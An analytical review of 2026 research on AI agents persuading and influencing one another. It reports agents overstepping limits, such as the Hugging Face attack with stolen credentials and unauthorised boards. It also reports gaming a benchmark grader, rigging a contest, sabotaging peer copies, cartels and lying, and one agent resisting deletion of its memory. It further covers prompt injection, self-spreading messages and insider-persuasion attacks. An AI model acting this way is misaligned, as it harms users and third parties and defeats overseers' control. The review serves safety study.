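Some of it is probably due to topic. Fewer than 2% of texts leaked in communities about memory or agent tools, but more than 16% did in the introductions community, where members are supposed to talk about themselves. Suppose that 5% of replies are in communities where 16% of replies leak, the other 95% are in communities where 1% leak, and no reply influences the next. A leak would then make it more likely that the thread is in a community with a high leak rate. The next reply would leak 7.9% of the time after a leak and 1.6% of the time after a clean reply, a nearly fivefold difference due to community alone. To separate the effect of topic from the influence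 of earlier replies, the comparison would have to stay within one community, and preferably within similar threads.

The researchers also ran a controlled version in which they froze the site, placed one agent in it at a time, and planted posts where fictitious agents casually shared details about their humans. They varied the number of planted posts across five levels, from none to one in every community. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, with 1,000 runs each. This design could have shown directly whether more planted posts cause more leaks, but the main results pool the five levels.

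An instruction not to reveal private information cut GPT-5's leaking texts from 2,296 to 482, a drop of 79%. GPT-4o's fell by only 20%, from 2,624 to 2,102, and GPT-5-mini's by 24%. The agents also tended to leak more the longer they stayed on the site, and several models reached leak rates of 50% to 60% by their fiftieth action. The checking model may have flagged some harmless texts, and Priyanshu and colleagues advise treating their rates as upper limits.

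In their abstract, "social pressure" means exposure to other agents' posts. No agent demanded a secret, offered anything for it or argued that sharing was acceptable, so the experiment has no compliance rate in the usual sense. All the posters were supposed to be AI agents, so there is also no human comparison for calculating an AI-sender excess. An agent might also start oversharing after reading a forum full of people who do. The practical danger is that an attacker may not need to address a defender at all, and could instead fill the defender's surroundings with examples of rule-breaking.

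### Requests from superiors and subordinates

If a sender's role affects compliance, changing only the role should change how often an agent does something unsafe. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* measured this in six models, and its basic result is that subordinates comply more than superiors. The models played pairs of people from 14 workplace hierarchies, such as a school principal and a teacher, or a head chef and a sous chef. Human annotators agreed that one character outranked the other in 96.5% of the pairs. One character made a request from a collection of requests that models should refuse, and GPT-5 judged whether the other complied.

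| Responding model | Compliance when the requester is the subordinate | Compliance when the requester is the superior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% | 2.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% | 3.4 points |
| Phi-3 Medium | 6.4% | 8.7% | 2.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 2.1 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% | 3.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% | 2.2 points |

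All six differences go in the same direction. They are small in percentage points but not in proportion, since GPT-4.1 complied 1.6 times as often with a superior. The estimates are uncertain, however. Human annotators disagreed with GPT-5's verdicts in about a fifth of the conversations they checked, and a separate comparison in the same study puts Llama 3.1 70B's difference at 1.1 points instead of 2.1. In that comparison, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model showed no extra compliance with superiors, though a 7-billion-parameter one did. The requests also varied, with some as mild as asking for a dirty joke, and an agent might defer to a superior who asks for a joke but not to one who asks for malware.

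Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* summarized the work in August 2026 by writing that AI agents "seem to obey authority". But the models played people with human jobs, so a model playing a teacher was responding to a principal, not an AI supervisor. No human took part as a sender, and no character was presented as an AI. The study therefore can't be used to compute an AI-sender excess, but it shows that rank can increase unsafe compliance when nobody in the conversation claims to be an AI.

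Instructions also changed the effect. When the researchers explained it in the prompt and asked the models to avoid it, GPT-5's compliance fell to 0.3% with superiors and 0.2% with subordinates. Qwen2.5 7B's compliance changed much less, to 8.2% and 6.0%. GPT-5 became stricter with both ranks, rather than just treating them alike.

The other model's capability may matter as well as its rank. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) assigned status to pairs of models and measured how often each deferred to the other. The less capable model deferred in 78% of trials, whichever status it had. When the more capable model also had the higher status, it deferred in only 37%. These are rates of deference, not of harmful acts, but they suggest that a defender might also yield to a hostile AI because the attacker runs on a stronger model. Comparing a powerful AI sender with an average human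 one would mix the effect of capability with any effect of being an AI.

### Separating identity, role and incentive

The difficulty common to these tests can be written as a sum. If we ignore the ways in which the causes may interact, the peer route's seven-point lead over the direct route in the malware experiment is:

difference = label effect + role effect + wording effect

That is one equation with three unknowns, and very different combinations satisfy it. These are invented:

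| Label effect (AI rather than human) | Role effect (delegating agent rather than user) | Wording effect (bare rather than pushy) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +7 | 0 | 0 | +7 |
| 0 | +20 | −13 | +7 |
| −8 | +15 | 0 | +7 |

In the top row, models trust AIs too much. In the bottom row, they are warier of AIs than of people but comply because the sender has the right to give them work. The bottom row is plausible. In the experiments by Martorell and colleagues, claiming to be an AI roughly doubled the odds of refusal for requests about power. If being an AI doubled those odds here too, a human dispatcher would have succeeded with about 90% of the versions, compared with the AI's 81%. The AI-sender excess would then be around −8 points, even though the experiment seems to show blind trust in AIs.

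For the hackathon, the sum must include another term for the bargain. The label's effect may also depend on incentive and role. An agent might obey an AI that its developer has placed above it but distrust one that approaches it on a forum, so an excess measured in one role would not apply in others.

Rank changed unsafe compliance when the models played only human characters, and the threat of replacement changed it when the forum stayed the same. Both effects have direct support, whereas the evidence on the label is mixed. On the evidence so far, role and incentive explain these failures better than trust in AIs as such.

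A preference for AI-written prose is an even weaker explanation. The message that succeeded with all 18 models in the malware experiment was a raw command with almost no prose. None of these researchers measured the models' preference for AI text or compared human-written and AI-written versions of the same request. The tests show that one agent can be a security risk to another, whatever the cause, but they don't link that risk to AI-AI bias.

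Which remedy would help depends on the cause. If agents comply because of the requesting agent's role, developers should restrict which agents can assign work and what they can ask for. If agents comply because they have an incentive to finish the task, they need a way to stop and report that they could not finish. Labelling messages from AIs would help mainly if the label itself lowered an agent's guard. Training may change each of these responses by a different amount.

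Some protections limit the damage from persuasion by either a person or an AI. Lupinacci and colleagues propose a separate program that analyses each command before it reaches the computer, and AE Studio's researchers recommend storing keys outside the environment where agents operate.

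## Effects of safety training, adversarial training and warnings

Training and warnings can remove most of an agent's tendency to give in to other AI agents, at least for the attacks researchers have tried. Their effect on AI-AI bias is much less clear, because researchers have mostly measured bias and compliance in separate experiments. The claim that the bias predicts compliance therefore lacks support for agents that have both safety training and some warning about outsiders. This is the case that matters most for defenders, because they normally have both.

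### Safety training and harmful requests

Comparing a model with a version that had less safety training can show what the training does. Anthropic keeps such "helpful-only" versions for testing. In a test described in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic asked the helpful-only version to run two influence campaigns on simulated social media, one to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting and one to inflame social divisions. It met 73% of the criteria for a successful campaign in the first and 55% in the second. The fully trained version refused almost from the first turn.

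Safety training can thus turn a model that completes most of a harmful task into one that won't start it. But these requests came from the model's user and openly violated Anthropic's usage policy. A hostile agent would try to make its request look harmless, and would often send it to the defender through a document or a shared channel.

The main experiments on AI-AI bias, by Laurito and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, tested only finished models, so they can't show whether safety training created the bias, reduced it or left it unchanged. All three are plausible. A model acquires much of its assistant style late in training and may come to favour that style in other texts. But training on human feedback could reduce the bias by teaching the model to prefer what human readers prefer. Testing both versions of Opus 4.8 on the same product descriptions would answer the question for that model.

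### Resistance to prompt injection

Resisting prompt injection is closer to a defender's job than refusing a harmful user, and a model can get better at one while getting worse at the other. This happened when Opus 4.8 replaced Opus 4.7 in May 2026:

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests refused | 91.2% | 95.1% |
| Malicious computer-use tasks refused | 89.3% | 81.7% |
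| Successful injections per attempt, coding | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Successful injections per attempt, computer use | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Successful injections per attempt, web browser | 40.0% | 31.5% |

The injection figures are for models that reasoned before acting and had none of Anthropic's added safeguards. Opus 4.8 refused more malicious coding requests than Opus 4.7 but fell for injections in coding material three times as often. It fell for browser injections less often, but professional attackers had developed those against Opus 4.7, which probably made them less effective against Opus 4.8. If a model's response to malicious users doesn't reliably predict its resistance to injections, its preferences among product descriptions are unlikely to predict it any better.

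Vulnerability also depended heavily on the situation. In the coding test, an automated attacker made up to 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. If every attempt against Opus 4.8 had had the same 7% chance, the chance of at least one success in a scenario would have been

1 − 0.93²⁰⁰ > 0.99999

and the attacker should have succeeded in all 40. It succeeded in 23. Opus 4.8 must have been close to immune in some scenarios and easy to mislead in others. A general liking for AI-written text would be present in all of them, so it can't by itself explain the difference. Opus 4.7 gave way in 24 scenarios, one more than Opus 4.8, although it fell for single attempts only a third as often. Which of the two is the safer defender depends on how many tries the attacker gets.

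Reasoning protected listeners in the persuasion experiments by Zhao and colleagues, but it did not reliably protect Opus 4.8 against injections. In coding, it cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 17.4% to 7.0%, but in the browser the share was higher with reasoning (31.5%) than without it (17.8%).

Anthropic also runs detectors that look for signs of injection in the model's internal activity. With its safeguards switched on, successful attempts in the browser fell from 31.5% to 0.5%, but in computer use they fell only from 7.1% to 5.1%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against a later model, Claude Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The models in the shopping experiment date from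 2024 or earlier, so we could learn little about defenders of this generation from even a precise bias score for them.

### Training agents to keep their answers

Most injections hide an instruction, but a persuader who is already a member of the group can argue openly. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, had four agents debate multiple-choice exam questions over three rounds. Three honest agents ran on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, and the fourth was an insider that argued for a wrong option. The honest agents' final answers were right 68.9% of the time without an attack and 25.4% with the insider. The strongest attack from earlier research reduced accuracy only to 42.8%.

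The insider argued for the wrong option by presenting a derivation that seemed to lead to it, stating the answer with great confidence, or claiming that the group had already agreed on it. Since the honest agents were language models too, a preference for AI prose gave the insider no advantage over them. Accuracy still fell by 43.5 points, so an AI persuader can do severe damage even when it isn't the only AI in the group.

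Hiding suspicious messages helped only partly. Ju and colleagues tried three filters:

| Defence | Accuracy with the insider present |
|---|---|
| None | 25.4% |
| Hide speakers with less confidence than the reader | 32.3% |
| Hide the message that a model scores as least reliable | 36.8% |
| Hide the dissenting answer with least support | 46.1% |
| Train the honest agents on attacks | 68.8% |

For the training, the researchers went back to the points in a debate where an honest agent had just read the insider's messages, and had the model write several replies. They labelled a reply "consistent" if it gave the same answer as that agent had given at the same point in a debate without the insider, and "swayed" if it didn't. They then trained the model on 5,652 pairs, each with one reply of either kind, so that it would favour the consistent one. For each pair, the training lowers this quantity:

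loss = −log σ(0.1 × (c − s))

Here c is the logarithm of the ratio of the consistent reply's new probability to its original probability, and s is the same for the swayed reply. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, c and s are both zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If c rises to 10 and s falls to −10, the loss drops to 0.13. Changes of that size can be small for each token, because a 100-token reply reaches c = 10 when each token becomes only about 10% more probable.

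The trained agents scored 71.3% without the insider and 68.8% with it, so the attack now lowered their score by 2.5 points instead of 43.5. They also resisted the strongest earlier attack, scoring 68.1% against it, although the training examples came only from the researchers' own insider. But Ju and colleagues didn't let the insider practise against the trained agents. A determined attacker would, and might find arguments that still work.

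### Whether trained agents still accept good arguments

The training rewards an agent for giving the answer it would have given without the insider, whether or not that answer is correct. About 31% of the honest agents' answers to the test questions were wrong even without the insider. If the training questions were about as hard, many of the "consistent" replies were also wrong, and an agent that changed to the right answer would have counted as swayed. The insider never argued for a correct option, so an agent could do well in training either by weighing each argument carefully or by refusing to change its mind.

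The results are weak evidence that training did not make the agents completely stubborn. Their accuracy without the insider rose slightly, so training didn't eliminate whatever benefit they got from debating. They also lost 2.5 points when the insider was present, whereas an agent that ignored everyone would score about the same with and without the insider. But that drop is small, given that scores under attack had a standard deviation of 1.7 points over three repetitions. The main results do not include a more informative test, in which a single dissenter argues for the right answer while everyone else is wrong.

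A second task in the same study shows that too much distrust can keep honest agents from reaching agreement. Three honest agents started at different positions on a line and had to gather at one of them, which requires somebody to yield. They succeeded in 45.8% of games. Adding a filter that scored messages for reliability lowered this to 25.1%, even with no attacker present. Ju and colleagues used their training only in the debates, so its effect on a task that requires yielding is unknown.

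Being hard to persuade does little harm if the defender's job is to check code against a fixed list of vulnerabilities. But a defender that reviews other agents' objections to its own decisions has to be open to persuasion, because some of the objections will be right.

### Training against rivals and training as subagents

Anthropic's experience with Claude, a commercial model, suggests that training a model to resist adversarial agents can have worse side effects than stubbornness. Anderson recounts that after Anthropic introduced such training, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending businesses. Anthropic attributed this behavior to the combination of this training and training in business skills, and left both out of Opus 4.8.

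In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation, reports finding none of the deception or power-seeking of earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than before. It also made less money than Opus 4.7. In the single-player version, where a model starts with $500 and runs a business for a simulated year, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 at the highest effort setting and Opus 4.8 with $2,992.

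Removing this training may have weakened Opus 4.8's resistance to injections in coding and computer use, but Anthropic dropped two kinds of training at once, and the models differ in other ways. Opus 5, the next model, resists injections better, but according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), it also set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. This suggests there may be a trade-off but doesn't confirm it. Perhaps a model that learns to resist other agents also learns to treat them as opponents. Anderson has a related worry that pressure to resist other agents will tie a model more firmly to its current goal and make it harder for people to correct.

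OpenAI seems to have had the opposite problem. Developers train models to work as subagents, which carry out parts of a task for a main agent. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training was an important reason its agents deferred to one another before and during the attack on Hugging Face. This is plausible, since an agent rewarded for doing what another agent asks may also comply when that agent has no right to ask.

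But the evidence comes from unusual models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, and Anderson notes that, for the tests, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests. Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, and that confirming this would help show how easily the behaviour arises.

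If both companies are right about the causes, training can make an agent more or less likely to comply with other agents. A buyer would then learn more from asking whether a defender was trained to obey other agents or to resist them than from testing which product descriptions it prefers. Such training might also change this preference, but a habit of following a main agent's orders has no obvious connection with a preference for certain writing.

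### Warning an agent about other agents

An organisation that buys a model usually can't retrain it, but it can add a warning to the model's instructions. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a warning against messages that spread from one agent to the next. In their main chain of tests, two agents exchanged messages. One carried a text that urged its reader to do something, such as run an installation script from an unknown source or delete a user's files. The text also told the reader to copy it and pass it on. Each agent lost its memory of the conversation afterwards, so the text survived only if the reader had saved it to a file.

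Agents that had copied the text into their standing instructions, which they read at the start of every session, infected the next agent in 55% of attempts. Agents that had saved it in an ordinary file did so in only 17%, mostly because they never mentioned it. The wording could be identical in both places, but the standing instructions carried more authority.

The researchers then added a paragraph to the target's standing instructions that warned of "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves", and infections almost stopped. Warned agents often persuaded the carrier to remove the text from its instructions. The warning still worked when the researchers used an automated search to find messages that would defeat it. The senders were AIs with or without the warning, so any preference the targets had for AI prose was too weak to outweigh it.

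This is the strongest evidence that explicit distrust can stop an agent from complying, but the warning described the exact attack that the agent was about to meet. That attack was also easy to recognise because it asked the agent to copy a text and pass it on, while a false claim that a program is safe has no such telltale feature. The infection rates also don't show whether warned agents refused honest requests, as models did in *Beyond Belief* when a single sentence allowed them to decline.

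A milder change, telling agents that they had joined a social network for agents, also reduced infections substantially. Some agents then remarked that they couldn't verify who was writing. Agents with no defined purpose were the most vulnerable, but a detailed personality offered little protection. For example, one agent playing a pirate agreed to the installation in character.

Even without a warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a separate test with teams of coding agents, however, both GPT-5.4 and Haiku rejected a message that called for AI systems to dominate people. Harmful messages generally spread less well than harmless ones, as one would expect if safety training makes agents judge a message's content and not only its sender.

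### Machine style under a warning

*Mind Viruses* also comes unusually close to testing whether AI style helps an AI persuader. Papadopoulos and colleagues had language models write self-spreading messages. Nearly all the models they tried kept returning to the same themes, such as consciousness, resonance and networks of "nodes", and used invented technical language. Rewriting the messages without these themes made the harmful ones less successful on average, so a typical AI style does seem to have helped persuade the models that received them.

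The effect was modest, since some messages without the themes spread well and one worked better after rewriting. The rewriting may also have weakened the arguments, and the experiment had no human-written versions for comparison. Most importantly for a defender, the warning stopped messages in this style. These results suggest that any persuasive advantage AI style gives hostile messages is small once the target expects an attack.

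Developers' rules give messages from outside agents no authority by default, which acts as a permanent, more general warning. But these rules differ from a warning that the sender is hostile, because an agent can follow them by treating a message only as information and still believe a lie in it. The rules also allow an agent to take the user's position, as a main agent does when it directs subagents, so a hostile main agent could give its subagents orders that look legitimate.

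He, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *To trust or not to trust* that agents treat all incoming messages equally and need a separate system to judge them. The drop in infections on the supposed social network suggests that this claim is too strong, at least for newer models. Their proposed system uses patterns in a model's attention to score each message on six qualities, and blocks any message that fails one. These include factual accuracy and logical consistency, but also whether the writing is fluent, grammatical and stylistically appropriate.

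The last criterion could build a form of AI-AI bias into the defence, because a hostile language model would rarely fail a test of fluency, but an honest person writing in a second language might. Polished writing is weak evidence of good intentions, and it gets weaker as attackers gain access to better models, so a defender's filter would do better to ignore polish.

### Whether bias and compliance move together

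AI-AI bias does not predict the effect of at least one kind of safeguard. Anthropic's injection detectors monitor the model without altering it, so its preferences between harmless texts, and therefore its bias score, should stay the same. Yet with the safeguards on, successful attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser fell from nearly a third of attempts to one in 200.

Each experiment on measures that change the model's own behaviour reports results for either compliance or preference for AI text, but not both. Ju and colleagues and Papadopoulos and colleagues greatly reduced compliance but report no test of whether their agents preferred AI text. In the CV experiment by Xu and colleagues, an instruction to ignore authorship reduced the preference for AI text, but nobody then tested whether those models could be persuaded to break a rule.

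Here too, there is some reason to expect that compliance with adversarial persuasion could change without a change in AI-AI bias. Ju and colleagues train an agent to keep its answer, but a model choosing between two product descriptions for the first time has no answer to keep. The warning in *Mind Viruses* concerns messages that promote their own spread, which product descriptions don't do. If neither intervention changes AI-AI bias, a bias score could not distinguish a defender that resists nearly every attack from one that gives in to half of them. If the bias shrank along with compliance, that would be the first good evidence that the two share a cause.

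## Incidents and open-ended trials with many interacting agents

Laboratory tests usually give an agent one attacker and a short exchange. Agents in real use may work for days among hundreds of others, with nobody controlling what they send one another. Two incidents and several open-ended trials in 2026 produced records of what can happen in these conditions. The records leave little doubt that agents influence one another, but the cause is much less clear because nobody varied the style of the messages or compared AI senders with human ones.

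### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

The larger incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which each agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway on an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning.

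The board started because of a fault in the benchmark. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken through the specified flaw, and an agent given one of these impossible tasks wrote the board's first message, asking for ideas. Agents soon found another way to work out the hidden strings. But they had concluded from the benchmark's published paper that a grader would check their transcripts and fail them for not using the specified flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so an agent could have passed by submitting its string. Hundreds of agents talked for days without correcting this mistake.

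### The reasons agents gave

The investigators had an AI system sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. Most agents had several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
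| Assignment by another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Nearly all of these agents wanted something that could help with their own tasks. Some also had a social reason, which was an assignment, a wish to help, or both. Depending on how much those two groups overlap, this applied to between 25 and 46 agents. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled the agents' reasons, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels closely. The same model also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident, and it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about.

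None of the seven reasons concerns the way a message was written. That is only weak evidence against an effect of style, because models don't reliably report what influenced them, as in the experiment with Queneau's passages. The messages themselves are better evidence. Most were strings of capitals, abbreviations and code names, unlike the product descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for Laurito and colleagues, so a preference for polished AI prose is an unlikely explanation. Familiarity in a broader sense may have helped, since agents often understood messages that seemed to lack essential context, perhaps because the same or a similar model had written them while working on a similar task.

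Transcripts like these can show that an agent changed course after reading a post, and what reason it gave. But every post came from an AI, and the investigation did not measure whether the agents preferred AI text, so the transcripts can't show that such a preference caused the change. That preference would now be hard to measure, because OpenAI has deactivated the prototype that about 95% of the agents ran on and closed it to researchers.

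### Urging, refusing and vetoing

Some agents had to be persuaded to run certain experiments on the grader, which were likely to ruin their own scores. A coordinating agent therefore appointed recruiters to find volunteers with little of their computing budget left. One volunteer agreed and then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent replied that the volunteer had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others, ending with "please honor commit". The volunteer was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget but decided that fairness required it to go ahead, and it apparently did. Others urged a different agent to sacrifice its run while it still had a very large budget. It agreed because it thought its chances were already close to zero.

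These are ordinary arguments about promises, drawbacks and benefits that a person could also have made. The agents' positions also mattered. The main coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Its apparent rank may explain some of its influence, since status also affected how much paired models deferred to each other in earlier tests.

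Other agents did not fully go along. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment abandoned its own attempt after calculating that the risk to its score outweighed what the group would learn. At least one agent refused to join the attack because it judged another agent's activity on Hugging Face to be malicious. Another continued to use stolen credentials but would not restart or delete the company's machines.

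Such restraint was rare, although many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. The agent that cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue also cited the fact that its task was impossible, and the transcript doesn't show which reason influenced it more. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

Agents could also use the board to restrain each other. One agent had found a way to send email and asked the others whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information), and the first agent obeyed. Deference to peers can therefore prevent harm as well as cause it, depending on what the peers recommend.

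### Peer influence, selection and opportunity

Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined it. Most agents found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, usually on an impossible task, so the high rate may partly reflect which agents were there, not only peer pressure. The investigators' transcripts cover only agents that used the board, so there is no comparison group of similar agents that never saw it.

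Selection alone could produce a high rate. Suppose that OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, of which 1,000 would have joined any attack that looked useful and 19,000 would never have joined one. If 700 of the willing agents and 500 of the unwilling ones found the board, then

willing share on the board = 700 / (700 + 500) = 58%

willing share of all agents = 1,000 / 20,000 = 5%

In this hypothetical case, the board changed nobody's mind, yet 58% of its users would attack, which matches the real share of about 700 in 1,200.

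Agents may also have joined because they had the opportunity. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that an attack could work and another posted a copy of the method. An agent that joined then may have been responding to a newly available tool rather than to an argument. In its technical report, OpenAI discusses reward hacking (getting a high score in an unintended way) and persistence among its lessons for alignment, and a persistent agent that looks for shortcuts would have needed little encouragement to join.

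Copies of a model can also act alike without any communication. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 30 agents started work on a shared game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. On the Hugging Face board, two agents apparently invented the same kind of personal mailbox independently, about five hours apart.

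Even so, the transcripts contain some clear cases of influence. In one, another agent inspected a later mailbox seven minutes after it appeared and decided to adopt the convention. Selection for cheating also doesn't explain why agents gave up their own scores. An agent that cared only about its score would have left the risky experiments to others, yet Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding of this kind. The best explanation is probably that agents already inclined to cheat found one another, and peers then changed what some of them did. Earlier training to work with other agents may have contributed to this influence. We can't tell from the data how many agents would have behaved differently alone.

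These agents don't represent a trained defender well, because OpenAI says they all had weakened refusals, and they were assigned to break into software. A defender with its refusals intact might have rejected the first proposal to attack Hugging Face, no matter how many peers supported it. But neither model was a "helpful-only" version, and many of the agents knew the attack was out of bounds.

### A second board on a German wiki

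In September 2026, researchers revealed that agents without a hacking task had built another board. They found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's (as quoted in *Import AI 472*, Clark, 2026). The agents had to look up information on the web and were allowed to read pages but not write to them. They used the wiki to ask one another for answers and pool what they had found. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, and the researchers also believe a separate group of agents was responsible (Fortune, 2026).

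The wiki makes it less likely that the Hugging Face board was specific to hacking tests. OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the company's models had tended to create unauthorised boards since at least May. If so, the tendency existed before the agents in the July incident met, so peer pressure among them can't have started it. Earlier training is a more plausible source, though agents may also have influenced one another during training.

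The wiki is weaker evidence about persuasion than the Hugging Face transcripts. It holds the agents' posts but not their private reasoning, so nobody can check why an agent followed a suggestion. An agent that read the wiki and ignored it would have left no trace there, so the wiki can't show what share gave in. The number of agents is also unclear, because *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 names that agents gave themselves, and one agent could have used several.

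The search for similar sites adds another selection problem. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though much of it is unconfirmed and OpenAI has acknowledged only the wiki. One volunteer had an AI agent search for odd names and phrases from already known posts. This is a sensible way to find more of the same behaviour, but it would miss agents that communicated differently or declined to take part.

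### Dishonest peers and hidden facts

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide which agents meet. In one of Anthropic's trials, a Claude model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the model could identify the liar by comparing them carefully. Nobody told the model that any scout might be unreliable.

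As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while that of Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better. All the scouts followed scripts, and a general preference for machine-written reports would not have helped the model tell the liar from the other three. It needed to routinely check the reports against each other. Anthropic did not test whether the models would have trusted human scouts as much, or whether a warning would have helped the weaker models.

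A companion trial tested for the opposite failure, in which agents ignore a peer that is right. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that favoured the better one were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 discussions, but groups running on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

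Human groups make the same mistake, because people tend to discuss what everyone already knows and drop an unusual fact once a consensus has formed. We can therefore explain the result without assuming that agents trust other agents for being AIs. In a team of defenders, the one agent that notices an attack might not mention it or might be outvoted. Making every agent more sceptical would help against the lying scout but could make this failure worse.

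### Copies of one model in conflict

If AIs simply favored other AIs, copies of the same model should cooperate best. Anthropic assigned three copies of a model to port one program, but told each to use a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Each trial had a four-hour limit, and Anthropic ran 120 trials per model.

Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the other copies were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. Some runs ended when one copy locked the rest out, and others when all but one gave up. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement, whereas 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had locked out the others and then relented.

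This is strong evidence against a loyalty that depends on recognising a familiar style, since the style most familiar to a model is that of its own messages and code. It is weaker evidence against a loyalty that depends on knowing the other party is an AI. One model raised the concern that its plan might harm "real colleagues", so some copies may have mistaken their opponents for people.

Compatible goals explain more of the difference between this trial and the Hugging Face board. Agents on the board could all benefit from a way to fool the grader, but only one copy in the programming trial could have its language adopted. In another Anthropic trial, agents running competing shops were each told to maximise their own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. After Anthropic removed the channel, they still matched prices to the penny without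 any persuasive messages, by watching the public listings.

However, agents' goals don't fully explain their behavior. Copies that think alike can fail together as easily as they cooperate. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, the agents could talk to one another, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, losing most of the reward.

In several runs, the truce between Mythos 5 agents included an agreement to settle the dispute with a speed contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and took care that the others did not notice. The losers accepted the result and dropped their users' instructions. An attacker might get further with a defender by proposing a procedure that looks fair than by openly asking it to break a rule.

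### Six agents and twenty researchers

Anthropic's agents interacted only with other agents, but most deployed agents also deal with people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server and lasting memory. Over two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with the agents, often as attackers. Four agents ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

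In a case reported by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added a "security test day" on which Ash was to make other agents shut down. Ash sent one of them a manipulative email to get it to shut down. It also gave another agent the link and explained the document, though the researcher hadn't told it to and the document contained no such instruction. Shapira and colleagues describe the email only as an attempt to cause a shutdown, but the case shows how a human attacker can turn a trusted agent against other agents.

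Other attempts to spread instructions failed. A researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system notice with hidden instructions for any agent that read it. The agent found the instructions, recognised the harm they could do and refused to pass them on. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image.

A researcher used guilt over a real privacy violation to win a series of concessions from Ash, including a promise to leave the server, but Ash refused to delete its whole memory file. It still refused when another agent argued, quite reasonably, that wiping a memory is not the same as death. This doesn't show that Ash trusted AIs less than people, because it had already refused the same demand from the researcher.

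In another case, one agent's influence made a second agent safer. A researcher asked two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, each to move a file, though the researcher had no authority over either agent. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the agents later compared notes, Doug warned that the requests fitted a pattern of social engineering, and Mira said it would stop complying. A defender that ignored all messages from other agents would have missed this warning.

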